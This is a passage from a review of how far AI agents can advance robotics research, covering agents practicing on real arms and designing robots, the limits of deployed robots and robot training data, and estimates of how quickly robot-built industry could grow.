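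Many failures came from rules the agents had made up during practice. Fable 5.1 set its maximum reach at 49 centimeters, which was correct only with the gripper pointing straight down. Tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended its reach to 56 centimeters. Agents often adopted such rules after a single mishap and never tested them again. Wang and colleagues checked all 116 failed or partly successful results and found none in which the scene made the task physically impossible.

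These are mostly failures of research judgment, and a better model might avoid them without any extra robot time. It could set up difficult scenes or test an old rule before relying on it.

### Acting live

The policies in those tests were programs that ran without the language model. Wang and colleagues also tried keeping the model in control during the task, after it had practiced separately in that mode. Each cell below shows the average score, with half marks for partial success. For block stacking, the score is the tower's height as a percentage of ten blocks.

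| Task | Fable 5.1, program | Fable 5.1, live | GPT-6 Astra, program | GPT-6 Astra, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana into bowl | 70% | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Push-T | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Cup upright | 70% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Block stacking | 71% | 52% | 17% | 60% |
| Spell "SEAR" | 40% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Average | 70.2% | 66.4% | 41.4% | 88.0% |

GPT-6 Astra did more than twice as well when it acted live. It requested about one new image per arm movement, and in at least 9 of its 25 test episodes it used an image to detect and correct a mistake. Fable 5.1 gained little from acting live because scripts it wrote still issued nearly all of its commands.

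The size of the gain is uncertain because each model had only one practice run per task in each mode, and the live tests used five scenes per task while the program tests used ten. Still, results improved on all five tasks, plausibly because a model that is watching can respond to problems it would have had to anticipate when writing a program.

Across all the models tested, the median episode took 12.8 minutes of robot time when the model acted live, compared with 3.8 minutes for a program. GPT-6 Astra's live episodes took roughly three to ten times as long as its programs, depending on the task.

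GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all five of its cup scenes, taking a median of 8.9 minutes per scene. That is too slow for most practical work, but it could be fast enough for collecting training data. At that rate, it could record 50 successful demonstrations in about seven and a half hours, and some imitation methods can learn a task from that many.

### How much robot time the agents wasted

During practice with programs, the robots spent only 34–42% of the session carrying out attempts. If the agents had needed no time to think or write code, the same practice would have been about 2.4 to 2.9 times faster. A model that wasted fewer attempts could save more time.

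Opus 5 sometimes wasted many attempts by continuing to practice after losing objects. While practicing "SEAR", it knocked three of the letters it needed off the table, starting with the S in the fourth hour. It wrote in its description of the scene that it couldn't complete the word without the S, but it continued for another seven and a half hours and made 62 more attempts. The final policy failed on all ten test scenes. In the cup task, it lost a cup and spent the next 169 attempts practicing with the two that were left.

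A person could have picked up the letter in a few seconds, or the agent could have asked for help if it had a way to. The gripper pads also wore through during practice, a problem that can't be fixed in software.

Agents can nevertheless learn quickly when the task resets itself. Fable 5.1 learned to type on a number pad with a 22-joint robot hand in two and a half hours. It typed the first 100 digits of pi three times, at about five keys a second, and got one of the 300 digits wrong. A keypad suits this kind of research well because the keys spring back and a computer can check every press.

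### Choosing which version to keep

An agent that trains many versions of a policy has to decide which one is best. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Yu (2026) built a system that manages training, evaluation and recovery from crashes without supervision. Yu tested it only in simulation, but the problem Yu encountered would be worse on a real robot.

Yu took eight checkpoints, which are versions of a policy saved at different points in training, and measured each in 200 attempts. The selection rules could use results from five tasks, and the other five tasks tested their choices:

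| How to choose the checkpoint | Success on the other five tasks |
|---|---|
| Always take the last one | 60.0% |
| Choose at random which ones to test | 54.4% |
| The system's best rule | 53.9% |
| The system's most cautious rule | 50.0% |

Yu calls taking the last checkpoint the "human" method, but it is a fixed rule that needs no testing, so the result doesn't compare the system with a person's judgment. The rule did best here because this policy kept improving until the end of training. It would probably have done badly if the policy had got worse near the end. The checkpoints that scored highest on the first five tasks were also different from the ones that did best on the others, so careful measurement led the system to choose worse checkpoints.

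As Yu intended, the cautious rule rarely replaced a checkpoint with one that was no better, doing so in only about one run in a thousand. But it required such a large improvement before switching that it often kept the worse checkpoint.

An earlier run shows why some caution is needed. The system recorded a 63% success rate in its second round and didn't beat it in the next two dozen. When Yu retested that policy over 1,200 attempts, it succeeded 56.5% of the time, so much of its original lead had been luck.

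Measuring all eight checkpoints took 1,600 simulated attempts. A real robot would need more than 13 hours to make that many at half a minute each, and the scores would still be noisy. Yu's system can save a person from watching the training overnight, but it gives no evidence that the agent makes better decisions.

### Agents that design robot bodies

*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to design the robot as well as program it, whereas the other studies used robots that people had already designed. Each agent had to build a small robot that could cross an obstacle such as a wall, a gap or a rope, and write a timed sequence of motor commands to drive it. The agent could use 132 types of part, including toy-brick pieces, motors and gears, and in some tasks a 3D-printed part of its own design.

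In simulation, the four agents together passed 98% of tasks at the easiest of three levels, 70% at the middle level and 48% at the hardest. An automatic search with the same parts and number of simulations passed no tasks. The agents found it much harder to design one robot for all ten obstacles, because a rope requires a light robot that hangs and a wall requires one that can climb. The best of these robots crossed six of the ten real obstacles.

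Nehme and colleagues based their first simulator on public data about the parts, and it greatly overestimated how well designs would work. Fifteen early designs passed in the simulator, but when people built them, none crossed the real obstacle in 44 tries. Tires slipped, joints came apart and gears lifted out of contact.

Claude Opus 5.5 then improved the simulator. It requested simple measurements, such as hanging bricks from a joint until it gave way, and compared videos of real runs with simulated ones. One kind of pin had less than a fifth of the assumed resistance to turning. Agents produced new designs using the corrected simulator, and 66% of those that passed in simulation also worked in reality. The rate was 77% at the easiest level and 42% at the hardest.

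When a robot failed at either of the two easier levels, the agent that had designed it watched the video and designed a new one. One round of redesign raised the success rate on real robots at those levels from 73% to 93%. In one case, Opus 5.5 saw its robot's spoked wheels spinning against a bump, lowered the friction in its simulator until the simulated robot failed the same way, and designed a new kind of wheel that worked. The new designs only had to cross the same obstacle that the old ones had failed to cross, so the result doesn't show that agents became better at designing robots in general.

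This is good evidence that a language model can help with hardware as well as software. An agent can improve a simulator by asking for the right measurements, and it can learn a lot from one failed prototype. But these were small machines made from existing parts, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent could develop the better motors or artificial skin that more capable robots may need.

It also took a lot of human labor. People spent an estimated 240 hours building, repairing and testing 135 robots made from about 13,000 pieces. The 18 redesigned robots took about two hours each. Agents could probably reduce this labor, because nobody had asked them to make the robots easy to build, and their typical design used 2.6 times as many pieces as the simplest one that passed the same task.

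### The jobs left to people

| Study | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues (ENPIRE) | Wrote resets and success checks, then chose and ran experiments | Built the stations, recorded examples, assessed the checks and looked after the robots |
| Wang and colleagues (SEAR, real robots) | Practiced, reset the table, and wrote programs or acted live | Built the robot setup and its safety limits, set up test scenes and confirmed the results |
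| Yu (simulation only) | Chose changes, trained policies and compared them | Set the goal and limits, and stopped a run that wasn't reaching its target |
| Nehme and colleagues (RoboBuilder) | Designed robots, corrected the simulator and redesigned after failures | Built, repaired, ran and filmed the robots, and judged the results |

Some of these jobs grow with the number of tasks, and others with the number of machines. Once people have helped set up a pin-insertion task in ENPIRE, eight robots can use the same code, and eighty could too, but a thousand different tasks would each need their own reset and success check. SEAR's agents learned to reset tasks by themselves, which removes much of that work, but they then practiced on scenes that were too easy. A laboratory might save much of the work and still get harder practice by letting agents handle routine resets and having a person set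 up a few difficult scenes each day.

Judging the results is harder to hand over to an agent. Li and colleagues argue that writing robot programs is becoming easy, while getting trustworthy evidence about what the programs do is still hard. An agent that writes its own success check can misjudge its results for hundreds of attempts, as Opus 5 did. A person who watched a sample of the videos would quickly notice the error.

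Most of the remaining physical work doesn't require much expertise. One technician could pick up fallen cups and replace gripper pads for many robots, since each robot needs attention only occasionally. Building prototypes takes more of a person's time, because every new design needs hours of work. At RoboBuilder's rate of about two hours per redesign, one person could build and test four a day, however quickly the agent produced designs. Nehme and colleagues suggest having robots build and test the designs, but leave that for future work.

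## What deployed robots and training data show about the limits

Researchers can learn from a robot that fails half the time, but a robot in commercial use, such as in a warehouse, has to be more reliable because people depend on it every day. The jobs that robots still don't do commercially give some idea of what a researcher-level model would have to supply.

### Where robots work without help

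*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, rates the best robot for each of 14 tasks, whatever its shape. It counts only robots that perceive and act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots because they repeat preprogrammed movements.

| Rating in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Production use | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |
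| Pilot use | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Works in the laboratory | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Serious limits even in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

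All three navigation tasks were at least in pilot use, while only one of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects had reached that stage. Navigation tolerates more error. A robot can cross a room 10 centimeters off course without a problem, but a robot that is 10 centimeters off when reaching for a glass will miss it or knock it over.

Even so, self-driving cars took a long time to go from working prototypes to paid service. Waymo had cars on the road in 2009, and Understanding AI (2026) counted 11 cities with Waymo robotaxis in September 2026.

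In warehouses, Amazon's Vulcan arm handles items as different as books and bags of Skittles at close to human speed, and calls a person when it can't manage one. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that robots like this succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. Figure's humanoid robot sorted packages with about 95% accuracy in an uncut one-hour video. At 500 items an hour, a robot with 95% accuracy makes 25 mistakes an hour and needs a person next to it, while one with 99.9% accuracy makes a mistake every two hours and doesn't.

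Robots do best where the work is uniform. DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with a 99% acceptance rate. Mixed laundry is harder. Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general robot policies, reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on items such as jeans. At a pharmacy warehouse in China, Understanding AI's reporter watched a robot take about 40 seconds to fetch each box. The robot also needed five minutes of training for each new product.

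Rivière and Denain conclude that the main bottleneck is transfer, the ability to handle new objects, places and tasks without much retraining. They think speed matters less. A robot that is three times slower than a person but works 20 hours a day does nearly seven hours of human work, most of a shift. Five minutes of training per product is tolerable in a pharmacy, but on a building site, where the surroundings change constantly, a robot that needed retraining for each change would get little done.

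### Holson's household challenges

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, a set of 15 household tasks that he thought would require new techniques. Robots that learn from human demonstrations mostly lacked force feedback at the wrist, fine control of the fingers and any sense of touch, and Holson guessed that they were precise only to within 1 to 3 centimeters. Despite these limits, they could fold a towel, but they seemed unable to turn a key. Entrants had to submit an uncut video of a robot completing a task autonomously in no more than ten times the time Holson took.

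He expected the hardest tasks to remain unsolved for a year or more. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported completing ten of the 15 tasks in December, including spreading peanut butter, washing a greasy pan and going through a self-closing door. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* puts the total at 11, presumably including an orange that the robot peeled with a metal tool, which broke the rules.

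The policies succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, and according to Understanding AI, nearly all the tasks took four to ten times as long as they would take a person. But most tasks needed less than nine hours of recordings each. Physical Intelligence's robots had no force sensors, which surprised Holson. He told Scientific American that cameras near the fingers seem to let a policy estimate force from how the rubber fingertips, or the bread, deform.

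Physical Intelligence also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model for these tasks, without the company's usual training on a wide range of robot recordings. That model completed none of them and got 9% of the way on average, compared with 72% for the company's own model. This is good evidence that robot data matters, at least for the models that robotics companies were using, which tend to be small. Michael, who argues that robotics depends only weakly on progress in frontier models, points out that Physical Intelligence's π0 was built on an open model with 3 billion parameters and Figure's Helix on one with 7 billion. Frontier models have since done simple tasks on real arms, though outsiders don't know how much robot data went into them.

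In January 2026, Holson set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* and listed what nobody had claimed from the first round. Star Motion Era, a Chinese company, says its robot has since peeled an orange by hand in 1 minute 47 seconds, according to Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics*.

| Task | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Peel an orange without a tool | Star Motion Era reports success |
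| Push through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Unclaimed in January, although Physical Intelligence had done the harder version, which opens toward the robot |
| Hang up a dress shirt that has one sleeve inside out | Unclaimed in January |
| Use a key dropped into one hand, without help from the other | Unclaimed in January |
| The 15 harder tasks, such as catching an egg, hammering a nail and putting on a duvet cover | No announced solution by September |

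The tasks in the second set have already gone undone about twice as long as most of those in the first. Some may be closer to being done than the table suggests, since entry is voluntary. Making a bed is on Holson's new list, and *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (Tao, 2026) describes a contest in Beijing in August where robots made up hotel rooms. The rules there were looser, and in the household event a run still counted at half weight if the robot needed human help. At the same games, a humanoid ran 100 meters in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person has. But Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reported that the robots struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails.

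The first set of tasks was solved quickly because a few hundred demonstrations were enough for each task in one setting. Holson warns that the same policy might fail with a different table, lighting or sock, and that each step toward generality seems to take ten times as much data. If a task needs eight hours of recordings in one kitchen, two such steps would require 800 hours, or 20 weeks of full-time work for one operator.

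### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg (2025) estimates the shortage of robot training data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*. He is a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. He calculated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The equivalent data for a robot is video paired with the robot's own motion commands. In August 2025, the largest dataset recorded by teleoperation held about one year of this data. If one more year's worth were collected each year, catching up would take about 100,000 years.

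Someone reading 300 words a minute without stopping would need about 73,000 years to read the 15 trillion tokens a model might train on, assuming 1.3 tokens per word. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) uses the same reading speed but fewer tokens, and gets 20,000 years.

The meaning of the gap is less clear, because nobody knows how many hours of robot recordings teach as much as an hour of reading. Goldberg thinks robots will need more data than language models because physical work is more complex. But children learn to handle most household objects within a few years, so learning these skills doesn't always require 100,000 years of data. Robot policies also start from models that can already recognize objects such as teapots, which is partly why Physical Intelligence needed only a few hours of data per task.

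The assumption of a constant collection rate is the weakest part, and Goldberg doesn't expect it to hold. Ambi's machines collected 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. Generalist, a company that trains robot models, has half a million hours (57 years) of real-world data, according to The Robot Report. Trendflows' *The 99% Line* puts the dataset at about 270,000 hours in November 2025, so it nearly doubled between the company's last two models. People collected the data by wearing pincer-like devices on their hands during ordinary tasks, so it isn't quite the robot data Goldberg meant.

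Growing the largest dataset from 57 years to 100,000 years requires about 11 doublings. That would take about 11 years if it doubled every year, or five or six years if it doubled every six months.

Paying people to operate robots is a slow way to collect 100,000 years of data. As Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), eight hours of that work gives just eight hours of data. At that rate, 10,000 operators working eight hours every day would need 30 years. Robots that do enough useful work to cover their cost are a much better source, because 100,000 of them recording for 20 hours a day would collect the same amount in about 14 months.

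In what Goldberg calls a data flywheel, a company combines conventional engineering with machine learning to build a robot that is good enough to sell, then uses the robot's recordings to improve it and teach it related skills. Ambi, for example, went from sorting packages to stacking them. Waymo does something similar, with remote staff guiding a car when it encounters something unfamiliar. But most industrial robots do nearly the same thing all day, and recordings of yet more packages won't help a robot learn an unrelated task such as buttering bread.

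### Unused computing power

Robotics companies were using far less computing power than they could get, as we would expect if data is the constraint. In a comparison that runs to August 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation were typically trained with about 1% of the computing power used to train frontier models in other fields.

Even that figure overstates robot-specific training, because it includes the earlier training on web text and images of any network that affects the robot's movements. Among the ten models for which robot-specific training is reported separately, the largest amount was about 10²³ operations. Grok 4, the largest frontier model in the comparison, used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 5,000 times as much. Many closed models, including Google's Gemini Robotics, are missing because Epoch AI couldn't estimate their training well enough.

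Several leading robot models come from companies that also train frontier models, so a lack of chips can't explain why they don't use more compute on robot models. Epoch AI suggests that scarce data and hardware limits leave them with no good way to use more. If so, these companies already have compute they could use to scale up robot models, and solving the data problem could bring fast gains.

Part of that overhang may already be in use. Epoch AI counts a frontier model that directly controls a robot arm as a manipulation model, and includes everything that went into training it. SayCan was an early case, which made it an outlier in the data. GPT-6.2 Astra would now be another, which would put manipulation level with the frontier. Its 41% on XDOF's two-armed tasks is therefore a rough guide to how far general training, perhaps with some robot data mixed in, gets a robot. That is much further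 than most people expected a year ago, but still well short of what a warehouse would accept.

### Whether more robot data helps predictably

The best public evidence that more robot data improves robot models, as more text improves language models, comes from Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. It compares models pretrained on different amounts of physical-interaction data, each then trained on only 5.6 hours of recordings for the task being tested. Models with more pretraining data succeeded more often on real robots. Different people collected the pretraining data and the task recordings in different places, so the models can't simply have memorized the test setting.

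Generalist acknowledged that GEN-0 still wasn't good enough for commercial use. Its successor, GEN-1, has an average success rate of 99% on tasks where Generalist says previous models averaged 64%. It works about three times as fast as the previous best and needs an hour of robot data per task.

GEN-1's results can't be credited to data alone, because Generalist also used more computing power and better algorithms. The company reported the results itself, on what it calls simple physical tasks, and says the model can't solve everything. But Rivière and Denain cite a larger comparison with similar results, from the Toyota Research Institute. It tested a pretrained model against models trained for single tasks in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, and the pretrained model did as well or better on nearly all tasks.

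The data shortage therefore looks more like a matter of cost than a fundamental barrier. Nobody has trained a general household robot, so the amount of data one would need is still unknown.

### What extra research labor could relieve

A researcher-level model could make each existing source of data more useful, but by different amounts:

| Source | Amount so far | Main problem | What desk research could add |
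|---|---|---|---|
| Internet video | About 35,000 years on YouTube | Flat images don't record exact 3D motion or force | Software that recovers the motion |
| Simulation | As much as the chips allow | Contact and friction are inaccurate | Better physics, once somebody has measured real objects |
| People wearing recording devices | 57 years (Generalist) | Robots have different arms and hands | Better translation from human to robot movements |
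| Teleoperation | About one year in August 2025 | Each hour of data takes an hour of work | Methods that need fewer demonstrations |
| Robots at work | 22 years (Ambi) | Very repetitive | Software that picks out the unusual moments |

Video looks like the biggest opportunity. YouTube alone holds video equal to about a third of Goldberg's 100,000 years, although most of it doesn't show anyone handling objects. Goldberg calls accurate 3D reconstruction from video a grand challenge that he doesn't expect to be solved in the foreseeable future. But it is a computer vision problem, so researchers can run most of their experiments on a computer, and AI agents are improving fastest at that kind of work. The data would still lack information about force, except where it can be inferred from how objects bend.

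Simulated data is harder to fix through software work alone. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass. Agents need real measurements to correct such errors, as RoboBuilder's agents did, and learned world models need real recordings.

Better algorithms are already reducing the amount of data each task needs. Physical Intelligence used 176 demonstrations to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, and Star Motion Era says it later needed 120. In August 2026, Generalist announced a model that could learn a new task from a single human demonstration, and Skild AI soon made a similar claim for tasks up to ten minutes long. If these claims hold up outside the companies' own tests, new tasks will need hardly any data, and the remaining shortage will be of pretraining data.

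Extra researchers would help least with proving that a robot is reliable. To be 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team needs about 3,000 attempts in a row without a failure. At half a minute each, that takes 25 hours. The same test takes nearly three years of robot time if the limit is one failure in a million, which might be the right standard if a failure could injure someone. A large fleet can share the work, but it has to be built first.

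Some faults also appear only with age. Agility Robotics found that a few of its humanoids had begun to fall over when they crouched, but recovered if they stood up again. A circuit board in the leg was flexing slightly with use, and after thousands of steps, crouching would disconnect a cable. The company first learned of the fault from robots that had been in the field for a while, though an AI model could have helped diagnose it and might have predicted it from the design.

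### Touch and strength

Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 for starting with whole robots, says that no robot hand has yet shown much general dexterity, and that today's humanoids won't learn it from their current training. People rely on a rich sense of touch, which most humanoid projects don't try to reproduce.

Robot hands have far fewer touch sensors than human hands. According to *And then we get the robots*, a human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors and can distinguish textures that differ by nanometers. One robot hand is advertised as having 17 tactile sensors, and one from the Chinese company Unitree has 94. Robot hands are also weaker, and better software can't make them lift more than their hardware allows. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand, while the hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 can carry 9 kilograms and the Shadow Dexterous Hand can carry 4.

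The case that touch limits robots is weaker than the case that strength does. Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter without any force sensors. People with anesthetized fingertips become clumsy and grip too hard, but they can still pick up a full glass without spilling it. Some amputees farm, weld and do construction work with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers operated by a cable. These amputees can still feel how hard their arm is pushing, which many robots can't, but their example suggests that intelligence can make up for a lot of missing sensation.

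Touch is hardest to replace for parts hidden from view, such as a connector behind a flange or a screw deep inside a cabinet. Repairs often involve such parts.

Endurance is another limit. Unitree's G1, one of the most widely used humanoids, overheats. An analyst quoted by Understanding AI says it can currently work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs 10 minutes of rest. At best, then, it works 60% of the time. Other designs may do better, since Unitree builds the G1 to be cheap.

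### What hardware research involves

ARIA's robotics program gives a fair picture of the research that might overcome these limits. *And then we get the robots* describes 11 of its projects: three on touch, five on artificial muscles and three on reducing the number of gearboxes. One muscle, which could drive a finger joint, has electrodes that squeeze layers of liquid droplets when a current flows. Another uses a rubbery material that contracts but needs a very high voltage, which the team is trying to lower. One touch project detects pressure through changes in a magnetic field.

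A researcher-level model would help more with some of these than with others. Physicists can accurately calculate the field around a set of magnets, so a model could try out thousands of arrangements before anyone built one. For the rubbery muscle, someone has to mix the material, apply the voltage and see when it fails. Testing a sample through a million contractions at one per second takes nearly 12 days, and speeding up the test would only be valid if faster cycling caused the same wear.

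### Whether production needs human-like hands

These limits matter less if factories can do without human-like hands, and people who expect rapid industrial growth argue that they mostly can. For example, engineers can bolt a welding torch to a robot arm, so the machine doesn't need fingers to use it. Some industrial arms can also lift 2,300 kilograms.

Some who make this argument have supported it by estimating what work an economy would need if its only purpose were to build more robots, chips, power plants and the machines that make them. They used US data on what industries buy from each other to identify the necessary industries, then sorted the work using a US government database of job tasks. Such an economy wouldn't need restaurants or schools. Holson's challenges are a poor guide here for the same reason, since they include tasks like peeling an orange that aren't needed to build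 a data center.

| Kind of work | Share of labor |
|---|---|
| Unnecessary, or possible for a remote worker | Over half |
| Operating machines, such as trucks and cranes | 6% |
| Reading instruments, measuring and inspecting | 8% |
| Moving about and working by hand | 33% |

About half of the manual work is in factories, 32% is outdoor work on sites such as construction projects, and 18% is maintenance and repair.

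The breakdown shows that most industrial work isn't manual, but it is much weaker evidence that robots could do the manual third. If AI took over everything else and the number of workers stayed the same, output could rise about threefold before manual labor became the limit. If robots also did the manual work in factories, the limit would be about sixfold. If people were needed only for maintenance and repair, which is about 6% of all the labor, it would be about 17-fold. Growth much beyond threefold would therefore require machines to do physical work that they mostly don't do today.

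The proponents have reasons to think machines could do the construction tasks. Robots with simple two-finger grippers already do a wide range of light work at a table when a person controls them. But recordings of such robots include few jobs that need tools or much force, and the proponents haven't checked, task by task, which construction work a machine could do.

Some of the sorting is debatable too. Sensors might well replace a person who walks around reading gauges, but somebody has to install and wire them, and wiring is among the things robots do worst. Machines can cut, strip and crimp wires for a vehicle, but none can lay out a complete wiring harness. Rivière and Denain found no robot that had attempted to connect the cables inside a PC. More encouragingly, CATL, a Chinese battery maker, says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability.

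Factories may also need less dexterity than these gaps suggest. Rivière and Denain describe a view that manufacturers have already divided their work between specialized machines and people who do the thinking, leaving few jobs that require only skilled hands. If so, existing factories would gain little from better robot hands and more from an AI that could plan production and handle exceptions. They also give the counterargument that cheap, general robots could automate small workshops that can't afford a custom assembly line.

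Maintenance and repair look like the hardest part to automate, because every breakdown is different and the faulty part is often hard to reach. In new plants, designers can avoid some of this by building equipment from modules that a robot can swap out, with the repair done later at a bench. In older plants, where the equipment was built for human hands, people would probably keep doing the repairs, and a plant with a broken machine would have to wait for them.

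## Models of a feedback loop between AI and physical production

The feedback loop closes only if robots supply something AI developers are short of, such as electricity, chips, experiments or training data.

### What robots supply today

The clearest evidence comes from power plants. *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026) reports that machines from Built Robotics are helping to build a solar plant for Hyperion, Meta's largest data center project. Ten of them work at the Louisiana site and drive nearly 1,000 piles into the ground each day, according to *Meta✴ отправила в болота Луизианы 65-тонных роботов на постройку солнечной электростанции* (ServerNews, 2026). *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (Obando, 2026) reports that construction firms on infrastructure projects already use a kit that lets excavators dig without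 an operator. The contractor MasTec plans to use robotics technology from the startup Gritt across its solar sites, according to *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects* (Thibault, 2026).

Each of these machines automates one step. If driving piles takes a tenth of a project's schedule, doing it instantly would make the whole project only 11% faster, because the panels, cables and grid connection would take as long as before.

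Chip factories are harder to speed up with robots because they already move silicon wafers between machines automatically and depend on specialized equipment, such as the lithography tools that print circuits. Better robots could help construct the buildings and perhaps make the equipment, but there is little sign of either yet.

There is good evidence that more robots speed up experiments in robotics. ENPIRE's agents worked a little over twice as fast with eight robot stations as with one. But most experiments on language models need only computers, so laboratory robots would help AI mainly by speeding up research on chips and materials.

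Companies also buy robots to collect data. Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* lists "data production" among the main uses of humanoids in 2025. This data improves robot policies, but it is not yet known whether it would also make a language model better at research.

| Return arrow | Best evidence so far | Strength |
|---|---|---|
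| Robots build power plants | Autonomous pile drivers on a commercial solar site | Good for single steps |
| Robots build data centers | Autonomous excavators could prepare the ground, but wiring is still hard for robots | Weak |
| Robots build chip factories | Automation inside existing plants | Very weak |
| Robots build robots | Industrial arms on assembly lines | Good for single steps |
| Robots run experiments | AI agents practicing on real arms | Good for robotics, weak for AI in general |
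| Robots gather data | Recordings from warehouses and from humanoids bought for the purpose | Good for robot policies, very weak for language models |

### Which loops need robots

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, separates three ways in which AI could speed up its own progress:

- **Software.** AI finds better algorithms and training methods.
- **Chip technology.** AI designs chips that do more computation for the same money.
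- **Chip production.** AI and robots make more chips.

Only the last of these, increasing production, needs large numbers of robots, and it is also the slowest to respond. A better algorithm can run on existing chips immediately, while a better chip design has to be manufactured first, and a large increase in production requires new factories. AI could therefore improve a lot through software before robots contributed anything. Robots would matter more if progress came to depend on having more chips and electricity.

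Once started, the physical feedback loop may last longer than the software one. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-sustaining growth is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason is that better algorithms may become harder to find, whereas machines that can copy themselves can keep multiplying without new discoveries.

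### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) divides this growth into three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally very small machines build things with atomic precision. Davidson and Hadshar call the paper a rough research note, and the third stage is much more speculative than the others.

In the first stage, workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones while an AI gives them advice and coordinates their work with everybody else's. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

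| Source of the gain | Factor | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People move out of office jobs that AI now does |
| Total | About 10 | The product is 12 |

This estimate looks too high. The best firms do well partly because they employ good workers, so multiplying the first two factors probably counts some of the gain twice. Manual workers also far outnumber office workers worldwide, so moving people out of offices couldn't double the manual workforce everywhere. Twice as many builders sharing the same excavators wouldn't dig twice as many foundations. Still, even doubling output in construction and manufacturing would be a big change, and it could happen before robots worked well.

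Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial loop to start later than the AI one because physical work is more varied and data about it is expensive. They also expect it to run more slowly. By their figures, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, while robot technology takes one to four years to double. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, but building millions of copies of a new robot takes years.

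### Two estimates of the robot doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long fully automated factories would take to double the number of robots. Both methods assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI labor.

The first method compares what factories are worth with what they produce:

*doubling time ≈ value of physical capital ÷ value added per year*

US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The paper gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip, but the ratio is the same.) At that rate, manufacturing takes about 2.1 years (5.4 / 2.6) to add as much value as its capital is worth.

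The doubling time is longer once the calculation accounts for the time needed to build new factories, the extra cost of building them faster, and wages, which are very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. But robots can work at night, and Davidson and Hadshar think this more than makes up for the cost of the robots themselves. They also assume that very capable AI would run the factories better and so cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

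So nearly all of the reduction from two years to one comes from better management by AI, and the evidence for that is indirect. They don't correct for compounding. If every new machine went to work as soon as it was finished, the same figures would imply a doubling time of about 1.4 years even without better management. Wear and tear would offset part of the gain from compounding.

The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. If a robot worked three shifts instead of one and was twice as productive as the average worker, it would do work worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

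A doubling time of five months is too short. The price of a robot includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the factory will make robots for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots is to double in two years, the new factories have to pay for themselves in two years, which makes that share five times larger. Even if the whole $100,000 were factory costs, the robot would then cost $500,000 and earn $480,000 in two years, so it would roughly break even. With a five-month doubling time, builders would also have to finish factories in weeks instead of a year or two.

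Davidson and Hadshar judge that these problems stop mattering at a doubling time of about two years, so they estimate one to two years. They then suppose that half of today's cost of building a robot pays for human thinking, which AI would do almost for free. This brings the second estimate to about a year too, though they give it less weight than the first.

The payback time depends heavily on the assumption about productivity. MERICS, a research institute that studies China, quotes the founder of the robot maker UBTech as saying that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. A $100,000 robot that did half a person's work on each of three shifts would earn $60,000 a year at American wages and take 20 months to pay for itself, before any of the corrections.

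Davidson and Hadshar end their appendix more cautiously than they begin it, estimating an initial doubling time of "a few years, rather than months or decades". They point out that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has at times doubled about every two years. A one-year doubling time therefore seems closer to the fast end of their range than to the middle.

### Why growth would speed up, and what would stop it

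Manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. An experience curve describes how much the cost falls with each doubling of production. If the cost of making a robot halves, the same factories can make twice as many, so the stock of robots grows twice as fast.

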